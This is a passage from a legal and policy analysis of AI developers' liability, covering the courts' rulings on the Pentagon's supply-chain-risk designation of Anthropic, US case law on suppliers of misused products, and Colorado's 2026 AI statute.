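Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Congress had given the appeals court in Washington exclusive power to review decisions under one of them. Anthropic therefore had to sue in two places.

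| | California, 27 August 2026 | Washington, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A military procurement law dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Was the designation lawful? | No | Yes, by 2 votes to 1 |
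| Why did the government act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had little evidence of a risk. Michael's four-page memorandum warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of an operation. The government did not answer Anthropic's evidence that it lacked the access to do this, and eventually argued that it could not trust the company. But the department had given Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, while the same two limits were in force. In April, after the designation, officials were discussing how to use Anthropic's newest model, Mythos.

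Lin concluded that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public statements, in breach of the First Amendment. She accepted that the department could choose another supplier, but not that it could punish Anthropic for speaking. Michael's memorandum supported her finding of retaliation, because it stated that the risk had increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

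The appeals court had already shown more deference in April, when it refused to suspend the designation. It weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing military procurement during an active conflict (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

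Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the September opinion, which Rao joined. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), he read the statute to say that to "manipulate" a product can mean to control it skilfully, and to "deny" its function can mean to decline to allow a use, neither of which requires a bad motive. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, so on this reading the company could be a supply-chain risk whatever its intentions.

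Anthropic replied that it had no remote "kill switch". According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the department cannot keep using models that are "trapped in amber". This is a fair point, because although Anthropic could not interfere with a model already on the network, the department would eventually need a replacement, and Anthropic would decide how it behaved.

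The majority was less careful about the raid. Katsas wrote in the opinion, collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that a dispute had arisen over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation. But Lin had found no evidence of what the Anthropic executive's question was about, and had noted that Amodei told the department he had no objection.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She inferred from nearby words, such as "sabotage", that Congress meant "manipulate" to cover subversive and deceptive acts, not a contractor openly enforcing its terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to agree to the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

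The two rulings on the designation can both stand because they rest on different statutes. Katsas wrote that he had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower statute. But the courts gave incompatible explanations of why the government acted. Lin relied on what officials wrote and posted at the time, while the majority relied on the sequence of events: the government acted only after Anthropic refused the term. The refusal probably mattered, since the department had tolerated Amodei's views on AI safety for years, but it does not explain why Hegseth tried to ban contractors from buying Claude for work that had nothing to do with the military.

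On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was still open in November.

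After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised government contractors, the intermediaries in this case, to consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). The designation does not require that, but a cautious contractor might still decide that keeping Claude for its civilian work is not worth the trouble.

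### A supplier that could switch something off

Microsoft was in a stronger position when it withdrew services from the Israeli unit that stored Palestinians' phone calls. It ran the servers, so it could check its own records and turn off particular services. Anthropic could have done neither for Claude Gov. If a newspaper had reported a clear breach of Anthropic's two limits, the company could only have complained, sued or refused to supply the next model.

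Even Microsoft's control had limits. The Guardian reported that the unit moved its recordings out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre within days of the first article and planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. A supplier can fairly be asked to end its own part in the surveillance, and Microsoft did so, but the surveillance probably continued.

Microsoft also took a smaller risk than Anthropic. It refused a foreign ministry some services while still selling it others, whereas Anthropic refused its own government, which could threaten its business with other customers.

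### The price of asking

Suppose the sister of a Cuban guard killed in Caracas wants to know whether Claude helped to choose the building he was in. The Pentagon will not discuss the operation. Palantir did not respond when Fortune asked for comment. Anthropic cannot comment on any operation and could not see the prompts. She is in the same position as the refused rental applicant, but with even less chance of getting an answer. The other difference is that military secrecy is legitimate in a way that the landlord's ignorance is not.

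By the test of Rubel and colleagues, Anthropic owes an account of why it put a model on a network it could not monitor and what it relied on instead of monitoring, but not of the raid itself, which it did not plan. It has openly explained its reason for the deployment, saying that it wants to support national defence within two limits. It has said less about what it relied on. Its statement that "We work closely with our partners to ensure compliance" would be more informative if Anthropic said what its partners have to report and whether it can check.

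But a supplier that tries to check how its product is used may now be penalized for it. Michael's memorandum listed the question about the raid among its reasons for calling Anthropic an unacceptable risk. Know-your-customer rules depend on such questions, but here the customer treated one as evidence of hostility, even though both sides thought the use in question was allowed. *The Cost of Conscience* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, warned that punishing Anthropic for its limits would teach the industry that "responsibility is a liability".

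One case cannot show how governments usually treat suppliers. This dispute was unusually public, and OpenAI's contract suggests that the Pentagon will accept some conditions. Anthropic might have kept its business if it had argued less publicly. Other suppliers cannot tell whether the Pentagon objected to Anthropic's limits, its question or the publicity, so their safest course is to avoid all three.

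The appeals court's reasoning adds to that pressure. If a supplier's power to refuse a use is a security risk, a company can look safer by giving up that power. OpenAI's safety systems, which could presumably block a request as it arrives, seem to give it more ability to "deny" a function than Anthropic ever had over a deployed model, but OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, signed the term. A future supplier might sign it and keep no safety systems, and could then truthfully say that it did not know what the military did with its model.

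An inspector general or a congressional committee with the right clearances could still ask for the risk scores that Claude Gov's monitoring tool records. This would not give any company a veto over operations.

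## Court rulings on suppliers of products that others misuse

American courts seldom hold a supplier liable just for knowing that some buyers will misuse its product. They are more willing to do so when the supplier encouraged the misuse, sold a faulty part or did some of the buyer's work itself. Few of these rulings concern AI, and most of those that do came early in a case.

What a ruling establishes depends on how early in the case it comes. A final judgment decides who won. A ruling on the pleadings comes before anyone has produced evidence, so the judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a valid claim if the allegations were true. A settlement ends the case without a court deciding who was right.

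### Video recorders and file-sharing

In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), Universal and Disney sued Sony, the maker of the Betamax, an early home video recorder, because people used it to copy television programmes. The US Supreme Court ruled for Sony by 5 votes to 4, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable for copyright infringement if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses.

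The Supreme Court majority found two noninfringing uses of home recording (Ochoa, 2026, *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*). First, some copyright owners did not object to it, including four sports leagues and the children's presenter Mr. Rogers, who was glad that parents could tape his show. Second, recording a programme to watch later was fair use even if the owner objected. This is the legal form of the toolmaker's objection, and a general-purpose language model would easily pass the same test.

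The Supreme Court limited that protection in *Grokster* (2005). Grokster and StreamCast distributed file-sharing software that people used mainly to copy music and films illegally. An earlier service, Napster, had kept a central index of files, and shut down when it could not comply with a court order to block the infringing ones. Grokster and StreamCast kept no such index, so they had no control over the software once people had it. An appeals court ruled for them under *Sony* because the software also had lawful uses.

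The Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, which lawyers call inducement. The Court cited evidence that both companies had courted former Napster users, that neither had tried to develop filters, and that their advertising income rose with use. The lack of filters alone would not have been enough to establish liability. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts, where Grokster settled and a judge held StreamCast liable in 2006.

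A developer of open-weight models is in much the same technical position as Grokster. That position does not make the developer liable, but it would not protect one whose sales emails had promoted the misuse.

### What counts as knowing help

A person who aids and abets a wrong can be liable for it without committing it. The leading American civil case, *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), concerned a woman who lived with a burglar for years and kept the accounts for the goods he stole. He killed a man during a burglary, and an appeals court upheld a judgment against her for the death, though she was not there. The court required that someone committed a wrong, that the defendant was generally aware of playing a part in illegal activity, and that the defendant knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong.

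In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court applied these requirements to technology companies. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Facebook, Twitter and Google, alleging that they had knowingly let the group recruit, raise money and spread propaganda on their platforms for years. The Court unanimously rejected the claim on the pleadings.

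The court accepted that the family had met the first two requirements, because the companies allegedly knew they played some part in what the group did. But nobody alleged that the attacker used the platforms to plan the attack, or that the companies treated the group differently from their billions of other users. The family also identified no duty to cut off customers who used the service for illegal ends. Weaker help requires stronger proof of a guilty state of mind, and in this case both the help and the proof were weak.

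The Court's reasons for not blaming the companies included that they did not seem to have screened content carefully before users uploaded it. This reasoning adds to the incentive Reed and colleagues described for developers not to look, which could discourage know-your-customer checks, since a plaintiff could use whatever a developer learned from questioning its customers. However, the plaintiff would still have to prove that the developer substantially helped with a particular wrong, and a developer that learned of the wrong and cut the customer off would face little risk of liability.

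Mexico's suit against the American gun industry involved a longer supply chain. Gun makers mostly sell to distributors, who sell to dealers, and some dealers sell illegally to people who supply Mexican cartels. A federal statute protects the makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns. But according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the statute makes an exception for a maker that knowingly broke the law itself. Mexico therefore argued that the makers had aided and abetted the dealers' illegal sales.

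Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a unanimous Court in *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* that Mexico had not plausibly alleged that gun makers aided and abetted illegal sales. Mexico did not identify particular illegal sales that the makers had assisted. Their failure to impose stricter rules on dealers was inaction, and the gun designs that allegedly appealed to cartels also appealed to lawful buyers. The ruling was on the pleadings and did not give the industry blanket immunity, according to Just Security's *SCOTUS Rules for Gun Manufacturers in Mexico Suit But Denies Blanket Immunity*.

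The ruling protects AI developers less than it might appear to. Mexico's lawyers had to prove knowing participation in a crime because the statute blocked most easier claims, such as ordinary negligence. AI developers have no such statute, so plaintiffs could bring those easier claims against them.

A supplier can be guilty of conspiring with a customer who misuses its product. In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a mail-order drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor who sold morphine illegally. The company had been told that an average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. It was sending this doctor at least 5,000 half-grain tablets a month, about 300 times as much morphine, and encouraging bulk orders with discounts. The quantities made an innocent explanation hard to believe. An AI developer's billing records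 could sometimes be similar evidence against it, but only where heavy use suggests something illegal, which scoring ten thousand tenants a day would not.

### Thirty-two closed accounts

*Cox v. Sony* (2026) is the hardest of these cases for anyone who wants suppliers to act on what they know. Over two years, record companies sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox's 13-step policy began with polite requests and could end with termination. It terminated 32 subscribers for repeated infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

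The Supreme Court rejected that verdict on 25 March 2026 and sent the case back to the appeals court. All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributory infringement, which means helping others to infringe (SCOTUSblog's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*). Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service "tailored to" infringement, with no substantial lawful use. Cox had done neither, and it had discouraged infringement, though weakly, by sending warnings and suspending accounts.

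For more than fifty years, lower courts had used a different test, under which a supplier was liable if it knew of the infringement and contributed materially to it. Ochoa criticizes the majority for ignoring the difference between a product and a service. Sony sold a video recorder and never dealt with the buyer again, while Cox kept providing internet service to customers after receiving notices accusing them of infringement. Applied to AI, the ruling gives a developer that can see what its API customers do and cut them off nearly the same protection as one that published its weights and can do neither.

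Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the majority's rule. She would have kept aiding and abetting as a third route to liability. In her view, Cox was not liable because it could not tell who was infringing. A notice identified only an internet connection, which might belong to a family, a hospital or a regional internet provider with thousands of customers of its own. This reasoning would protect an AI developer whose reseller does not disclose its customers, but would give much less protection to one that had received fifty complaints about a single named firm.

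Within weeks of the *Cox* decision, the Singapore firm Nanonoble cited it in asking a court to dismiss Disney's contributory infringement claims (Robertson, 2026, *AI companies lean on Cox opinion in seeking dismissal*). By July, several groups of plaintiffs had dropped such claims against AI companies, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Cox Communications decision continues to wipe out contributory infringement claims* (2026). In *Lee v. SBS*, a judge ruled on the pleadings that eBay had not induced infringement merely by knowingly leaving up listings for karaoke machines that allegedly contained pirated songs (Eric Goldman's blog, *eBay Defeats Contributory Copyright Claim*).

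*Cox* did not change vicarious liability, a separate copyright doctrine. Under it, a company is liable even for infringement it did not know about if it had the right and ability to supervise the infringer and profited directly from the infringement. Most courts have treated the power to end someone's access as enough supervision, so an API developer would usually meet that requirement and an open-weight developer would not.

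The argument would then be about profit. The appeals court in *Cox* had already thrown out the vicarious claim because subscribers paid a flat monthly fee regardless of what they did online. AI developers often charge by the amount of text a model reads and writes, so they earn a little more from every request, lawful or not. A plaintiff would probably still have to show that the chance to infringe attracted customers. In *Cox*, it was not enough that the subscribers with the most infringement notices also tended to pay more for data.

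These rulings don't help the refused rental applicant much, because the wrong done to her was a careless error. Nobody in the chain meant to confuse her with her namesake, so there was no scheme for the developer to assist or promote.

### Choosing not to know

A supplier cannot always escape liability by avoiding the facts. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a Hong Kong firm, Pentalpha, had copied a French company's deep fryer, then hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court upheld the verdict against Pentalpha, holding that "willful blindness" can take the place of knowledge if the defendant believed a fact was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it.

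Recklessness and negligence do not amount to wilful blindness. A developer that neglects to read its logs is probably not wilfully blind, but one whose managers ordered staff to stop reading them after the first complaints might be. Dennis Thompson's moral test is stricter, since he would not excuse negligent ignorance.

Trademark law comes closer to Thompson's view. In *Inwood v. Ives* (1982), a drug company sued makers of generic capsules because some pharmacists were passing the generics off as its brand. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is responsible if it keeps supplying someone it knows "or has reason to know" is infringing. The trial judge had found against the drug company on the facts, however, and the Court sent the case back because the appeals court had wrongly set those findings aside.

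Under that test, a developer would gain nothing by ignoring obvious signs of misuse. Ochoa expects trademark defendants to argue that *Cox* has undermined the test, since it and the *Cox* standard are almost identical apart from the words "reason to know".

### Faulty parts

Product liability does not depend on whether the supplier wanted to help anyone do wrong. Under the component-supplier doctrine, as the American Law Institute summarized it in 1998, the maker of a part is liable for harm from the finished product if either the part itself was defective and caused the harm, or the maker was substantially involved in integrating the part into the product's design and this made the product defective.

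The classic case involved more than 10,000 jaw implants containing Teflon. DuPont made the Teflon and sold it to Vitek, a small Texas company that designed the implants. The implants broke down inside patients' jaws, Vitek went bankrupt, and the patients sued DuPont. In *In re TMJ Implants* (1996), a federal appeals court upheld judgment for DuPont because Teflon was safe in many other products, DuPont had not designed the implant, and it had told Vitek to rely on its own medical judgment.

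The ruling is sensible because a company that sells a general-purpose material can't employ experts in every field where somebody might use it. The case also shows how Shavell's judgment-proof problem affects patients, since the firm at fault had no money to compensate them and DuPont, which did, was not at fault. DuPont nevertheless stopped selling materials for permanent implants, and in 1998 Congress passed a law protecting such suppliers. Holding suppliers liable too readily can cut off useful products as well as dangerous ones.

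A supplier that warns its buyer of a danger can still be liable to people the buyer fails to warn. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a man who developed cancer after handling asbestos pipe at work sued a broker that had supplied asbestos to the pipe's maker, Johns-Manville. The California Supreme Court explained that a supplier may leave it to a buyer to warn the people at risk only under two conditions. The supplier must have warned the buyer or known that the buyer was already aware of the danger, and it must have reasonably relied on the buyer to pass the warning on. The buyer's expertise alone did not make that reliance reasonable. The ruling allowed judgment to be entered on the jury's verdict against the broker.

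A useful test for a clause that makes a deployer review each score is whether the developer has good reason to expect the review to happen. A developer could reasonably rely on a software firm that had shown it how the review worked, but relying on a firm whose advertising promised landlords instant decisions without staff would be harder to justify.

The component doctrine has come up in one prominent AI case. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son killed himself following months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app made by Character Technologies. She also sued Google, which supplied the company with computing power. The app's founders had built an earlier chatbot at Google. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let nearly all the claims proceed, including those against Google, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*. The center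 supported Garcia's side and welcomed the ruling.

Conway found it plausible that Google had supplied a component and taken a substantial part in building its technology into the app. Ruling only on the pleadings, she also allowed an aiding and abetting claim to proceed. Google was much closer to this customer than most developers are to theirs, since it had employed the founders and later rehired them and licensed the company's technology. In January 2026, the parties reportedly agreed to settle on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided what Google had done.

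In the tenancy case, the developer's liability would depend on how it had dealt with the software firm. If the model often treats people who share a name as one person, the applicant could call it a defective component. The developer would answer that the model worked properly and that the firm gave it only a name. That answer would be weaker if the developer's engineers had helped write the instructions for scoring tenants, because they would then have taken part in the design.

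### Doing the customer's job

Some software makes part of a decision that the law regulates, such as whom to hire. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He alleged that Workday's screening tools discriminated against applicants who were Black, over 40 or disabled.

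Workday replied that it was not the employer. But American discrimination statutes also cover an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be one. According to Mobley, employers had given Workday their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. Lin contrasted this with a spreadsheet, which sorts applicants only by criteria that the employer enters. She was also concerned that employers might otherwise escape the law by giving the task to a software company that nobody could sue.

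The judge's order in *Mobley v. Workday* was a ruling on the pleadings. She did not decide whether the software discriminated, and she dismissed Mobley's claim that Workday had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025, in another preliminary ruling, she allowed other applicants over 40 to be notified and join the case.

In Massachusetts, a landlord turned down Mary Louis, a Black woman with a housing voucher, for a flat after SafeRent Solutions gave her a low tenant-screening score. SafeRent argued that landlords made the decisions. In 2023, a federal judge let her discrimination claim proceed because landlords allegedly relied on a score whose workings they could not see. SafeRent settled the following year for about $2.3 million without admitting fault, and agreed to stop scoring applicants with vouchers unless outside experts had validated the method.

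These two cases cast doubt on the software firm's reply that it only supplies a score. They are less relevant to the underlying model's developer. A landlord who uses the tool has delegated something to the software firm, but has probably never heard of the developer. The developer would be closer to an agent if it sold a ready-made screening product, or if it had agreed to choose the standards by which the model ranked tenants.

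### Supplying the means of deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, argues that suppliers are responsible when they equip others to deceive. This theory goes back to *FTC v. Winsted Hosiery* (1922). Winsted labelled underwear as "natural wool" although some of it contained as little as 10 per cent wool. Shopkeepers knew what the labels meant, but their customers did not. The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order against Winsted because the company had given shops the means to mislead customers.

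In September 2024 the FTC applied this theory to Rytr, an AI writing service with a feature for producing customer reviews. A user could type a few words and receive a review containing specific details the user had not supplied. Some subscribers had generated hundreds of reviews, and a few had generated tens of thousands. Rytr settled without admitting fault, and in December the Commission finalized an order that barred it from selling any service dedicated to writing reviews.

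Two of the five commissioners dissented. Andrew Ferguson objected that the complaint did not identify a single false review posted by anyone. A user might also have had an honest purpose, such as getting a first draft to correct. Text from Rytr would deceive nobody until a user published it as genuine, unlike Winsted's label, which was false before it left the factory.

Ferguson later became the FTC's chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the Commission set the order aside. It concluded that the complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order burdened AI innovation. No court ruled on the theory. The dissenters had a good point about proof, but a subscriber who generates 10,000 reviews is unlikely to have bought 10,000 products. The Commission might have done better to investigate what those subscribers did with the reviews.

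A legislature can avoid some of this difficulty by making it illegal to supply the product. Minnesota banned companies from providing "nudification" tools, which make fake nude images of real people. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a court to block the law. In September 2026 Judge Donovan Frank refused, calling the ban "a direct response to the unique harms" of the technology (Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*). His ruling was preliminary and concerned xAI's own tool.

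### An alleged cut-out

In March 2026, three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI after someone used AI to make sexual images and videos of them as girls. WPLN reported that the person who made the images had not used xAI's chatbot, Grok, or its social network, X. According to Fortune (2026), the complaint alleges that he used another company's app, which had licensed xAI's technology or bought access to Grok and served "as a cut-out or middleman."

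In July, the plaintiffs added Stability AI, which released the Stable Diffusion image models, to the suit (NPR's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*). The plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, says that Stability AI's open-weight models were trained on child abuse images, lacked adequate safeguards and became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps.

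The claims are pending, and no court appears to have ruled so far in 2026 on whether a model developer is liable for a product that an unrelated company built with its model. The two defendants would need different defences. If the app sent its requests to xAI, the company's logs could be evidence against it, whereas the claim against Stability AI depends on how it trained and released the models.

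*Cox* would help both companies if the plaintiffs could show only that the companies knew of the misuse, but it is a copyright case and does not bind a court deciding on other grounds. It would help much less if the plaintiffs showed that a model was defective when the developer released it. A "nudify" app has few lawful uses, unlike the general model it runs on, so a plaintiff would want to find out what xAI's staff knew about the app when they sold access.

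### Why settlements leave so little behind

Other companies learned from *Garcia* that a judge might let such a case go ahead, but not whether Google's conduct was wrong. Judge Conway's ruling does not bind other judges, and because the case settled, no appeals court reviewed it. SafeRent changed its practices, but a rival with an identical product has no legal duty to do the same. Settlement terms are often secret, so a later plaintiff may not know what the earlier claim was worth.

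The legal scholar Marc Galanter pointed out in 1974 that a company facing many similar lawsuits cares about the legal rule as well as the money. It can pay to settle the cases it might lose and fight the ones it expects to win. An injured person usually has only one case and needs the money now. Over time, the published rulings can come to favour suppliers, even if suppliers settled most of the strong claims against them.

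That is a reason to be cautious about all of these precedents, but the families who settled are not to blame. Garcia sued over her son's death, and nobody could expect her to spend years in court to clarify the law for others.

### Warnings as evidence

AI developers have predicted harm from their own products more publicly than most industries have. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Behind the Curtain*, imagine a plaintiff's lawyer reading Sam Altman's and Dario Amodei's warnings to a jury. Product liability often depends on whether the harm was foreseeable, and punitive damages on whether the company knew of the danger and sold the product anyway. VandeHei and Allen conclude that the most candid companies create the most evidence against themselves, and they expect company lawyers to push for less candour.

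The argument conflates general warnings about AI with warnings about specific faults. A chief executive's statement that AI could threaten humanity has almost no bearing on whether a model confuses tenants who share a name. The statement would not prove aiding and abetting either, because in *Taamneh* even awareness of actual misuse was not enough. Negligence depends on what a reasonable developer would have foreseen, so a developer that stayed silent and ran no tests could still lose the case.

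General warnings about AI have also led people to ask whether anyone could sue to stop its development before a disaster. The lawyers in Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* urged caution. A plaintiff in an American federal court normally has to show an injury that has happened or is about to happen, and a prediction about the technology as a whole is rarely enough.

A specific finding creates far more legal risk for the company that makes it. If a developer's engineers report that the model merges people with the same name in 3 per cent of searches, the refused applicant can use the report to show what the developer knew. Garcia's complaint relied partly on concerns Google staff had raised about such chatbots before the founders left. A lawyer who read that complaint might well tell researchers to put less in writing.

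But a specific warning can also prevent harm, which reduces the number of claims. Suppose a model's errors would cause 100 applicants to lose a flat, and each has a claim worth $10,000. If the developer says nothing and 30 per cent of the claims succeed, it pays $300,000. Suppose publishing the fault raises the success rate to 45 per cent, because the developer has admitted it. If deployers then prevent 40 of the errors, the developer pays for 45 per cent of 60 claims, or $270,000. If they prevent only 20, it pays $360,000. The warning saves the developer money only if it prevents more than a third of the errors, although applicants are better off either way.

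These figures are invented, but they show when the worry is justified. Liability penalizes candour most when a warning helps victims in court but deployers can do little with it. A developer can reduce that penalty by giving customers a fix along with the warning.

Candour can also help a defendant. Cox's warnings to subscribers, though feeble, counted as evidence that it had not encouraged infringement, and DuPont benefited from what it had told Vitek. VandeHei and Allen expect AI companies to argue similarly that they spoke openly about the dangers and worked to protect users. That defence would be strongest for a company whose conduct matched its words. A developer that warned of a fault and then sold the model for the very use it had warned against would give the plaintiff a strong argument for punitive damages.

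Under the US federal rules of evidence, a plaintiff generally cannot use repairs made after an accident to prove that the maker was at fault, partly because makers might otherwise put off repairs. The rule does not cover warnings or test results from before the accident. Extending it to them would encourage developers to record them, but it would also take away the best evidence the refused applicant could hope to find.

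The table sets out what courts look at under each test.

| Test | Knowledge | Control | Design | Intent | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful use (*Sony*) | General knowledge is not enough | Not required | Product must be capable of substantial lawful uses | Not presumed from the sale | Not decisive |
| Inducement (*Grokster*, *Cox*) | Not enough alone | Lack of it is no defence | Missing filters can support other evidence | Required | Can support other evidence |
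| Aiding and abetting (*Taamneh*, *Smith & Wesson*) | Required | Failing to use it is rarely enough | Neutral features count for little | Conscious participation in the wrong | Ordinary profit is not enough |
| Continued supply (*Inwood*) | Actual knowledge, or reason to know | Supplier keeps supplying | Not decisive | Not required | Not required |
| Vicarious infringement | Not required | Right and ability to supervise | Not decisive | Not required | Direct profit from the infringement |
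| Component supplier (*TMJ Implants*, *Garcia*) | Matters for warnings | Substantial part in the finished design | Defect in the part or the finished product | Not required | Not required |
| Agency (*Mobley*) | Not required for discriminatory effects | Customer handed over part of the decision | Software does more than apply the customer's criteria | Not required for discriminatory effects | Not required |
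| Means of deception (*Winsted*, *Rytr*) | Disputed for general tools | Not required | Strongest if the thing supplied is itself deceptive | Disputed for general tools | Not required |

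## Laws that divide duties between developers and deployers

Legislatures have mostly made developers responsible for the uses they intended. This protects developers from liability for customers they never wanted, but it can also protect a developer that forbids a use in writing and never checks whether customers comply. European product law is stricter and holds developers responsible for uses they could have foreseen, though only for some kinds of harm. Courts have had little chance to apply any of these laws.

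### Colorado's rule for sharing fault

In 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive US state law on AI. It would have required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Companies complained about the burden, and xAI sued to block the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*. Before it took effect, Governor Jared Polis signed a narrower replacement on 14 May 2026, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

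The new law covers software that uses personal data to produce scores, rankings or recommendations, if these materially influence a decision about housing, work, credit or another listed field. It has only two roles, developer and deployer. The landlord in the tenancy case is a deployer. The software firm is a developer because it sells the tool, and the company that built the model is also a developer if it designed, marketed or configured the model for such tools.

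The rules on liability apply only to discrimination claims. Confusing two people who share a name is not in itself discrimination, but the applicant might have a claim if matching by name alone harmed one ethnic group more than others. Such a disparity is plausible. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau pointed out in 2021 that these mistakes are more likely for Hispanic, Black and Asian people, because surnames vary less in those groups.

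Suppose she wins such a claim, and her loss is $100,000. To keep the example to two parties, suppose a letting company built the screening tool itself, for its own flats. The court finds the letting company 80 per cent at fault and the model's developer 20 per cent, but the letting company is insolvent.

| Rule | Developer pays | Applicant's uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $20,000 | $80,000 |
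| Joint and several liability | $100,000 | $0 |
| Developer not liable because the use was not an intended one | $0 | $100,000 |

Colorado's statute divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. It creates no joint and several liability beyond what existing law permits. Since 1986, Colorado's general rule for injury claims has been several liability, except for defendants who deliberately pursue a common plan. If a court applied that rule to her claim, she would collect $20,000.

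Many other American states compromise by letting a plaintiff collect the whole award only from a defendant whose share of the fault exceeds a threshold, often half. This rule would not help her either, because the developer's share is only a fifth.

The last row of the table matters more than the choice between the first two. If the developer is not liable because it did not intend the use, she collects nothing under either rule. The statute leaves other claims open, including product liability, so she might still recover something through one of those.

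### What a written ban is worth

Under the Colorado statute, a developer is liable for discrimination only to the extent that the deployer used the product in a way the developer "intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured, or contracted for". Any one of these is apparently enough. If a developer's terms forbid tenant screening but its sales staff market the product to tenant-screening firms, the ban therefore does not protect the developer from liability, because it marketed that use. This conduct most clearly met Rubel and colleagues' definition of laundering.

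The rule works less well against a developer that keeps quiet about a use it has banned. Suppose one developer bans tenant screening, never mentions it in its marketing, sells access to anyone with a credit card and does not read its logs. Another permits tenant screening, warns customers about shared names and checks a sample of the traffic. If both models contribute equally to the same kind of discrimination, the second developer owes its share of the award even though it dealt openly with the risk, while the first owes nothing.

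There is a fair case for protecting the first developer. It had no reason to test its model on rental applications, and a deployer that ignores a clear ban is mostly to blame. The case is weaker once the developer knows about the use. If its staff notice in March that a customer is ranking tenants, and it renews the contract in June and leaves the account open until December, the use is still not one it intended. But the applicant's lawyer could argue that renewing with that knowledge amounted to contracting for the use, and the statute does not settle whether it did.

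Elsewhere in the statute, knowledge does matter, but in a way that discourages companies from checking how their products are used. A company that makes a component does not count as a developer if it has no "actual knowledge" that someone has built the component into a decision-making tool. It can lose this exemption if it reads its logs and learns of the use. Reed and colleagues worried about the same incentive in regulated businesses.

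One provision of the law exempts chatbots and similar products that answer consumers' questions if a usage policy forbids using them for important decisions about people and nobody markets or configures them for that purpose. The developer does not have to enforce the policy.

Colorado is stricter about indemnities and voids any contract term that makes one party pay for the other's own part in unlawful discrimination. Llama's licence, for example, makes the user cover third-party claims against Meta. In Colorado, a licence like that could not make a landlord who used the model as Meta intended pay for Meta's own part in the discrimination.

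*Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* (Dupree and Bates, 2026) describes such indemnity terms as completely void, but a developer can keep its indemnity if the use was not an intended one and the developer gave deployers the documents the statute requires. Since the developer would owe no damages under this part of the law in that case, the indemnity would mainly be useful for legal costs and other claims.

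### A name, a correction and a review

The rest of the Colorado law may help the refused applicant more than its rules on damages. Within 30 days of refusing her, the landlord must explain what part the score played and how she can ask for the name of the tool and its developer. Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, lets a customer withhold the names of the model and its developer. The applicant may be given the software firm's name rather than the model developer's, but she would at least know whom to ask next.

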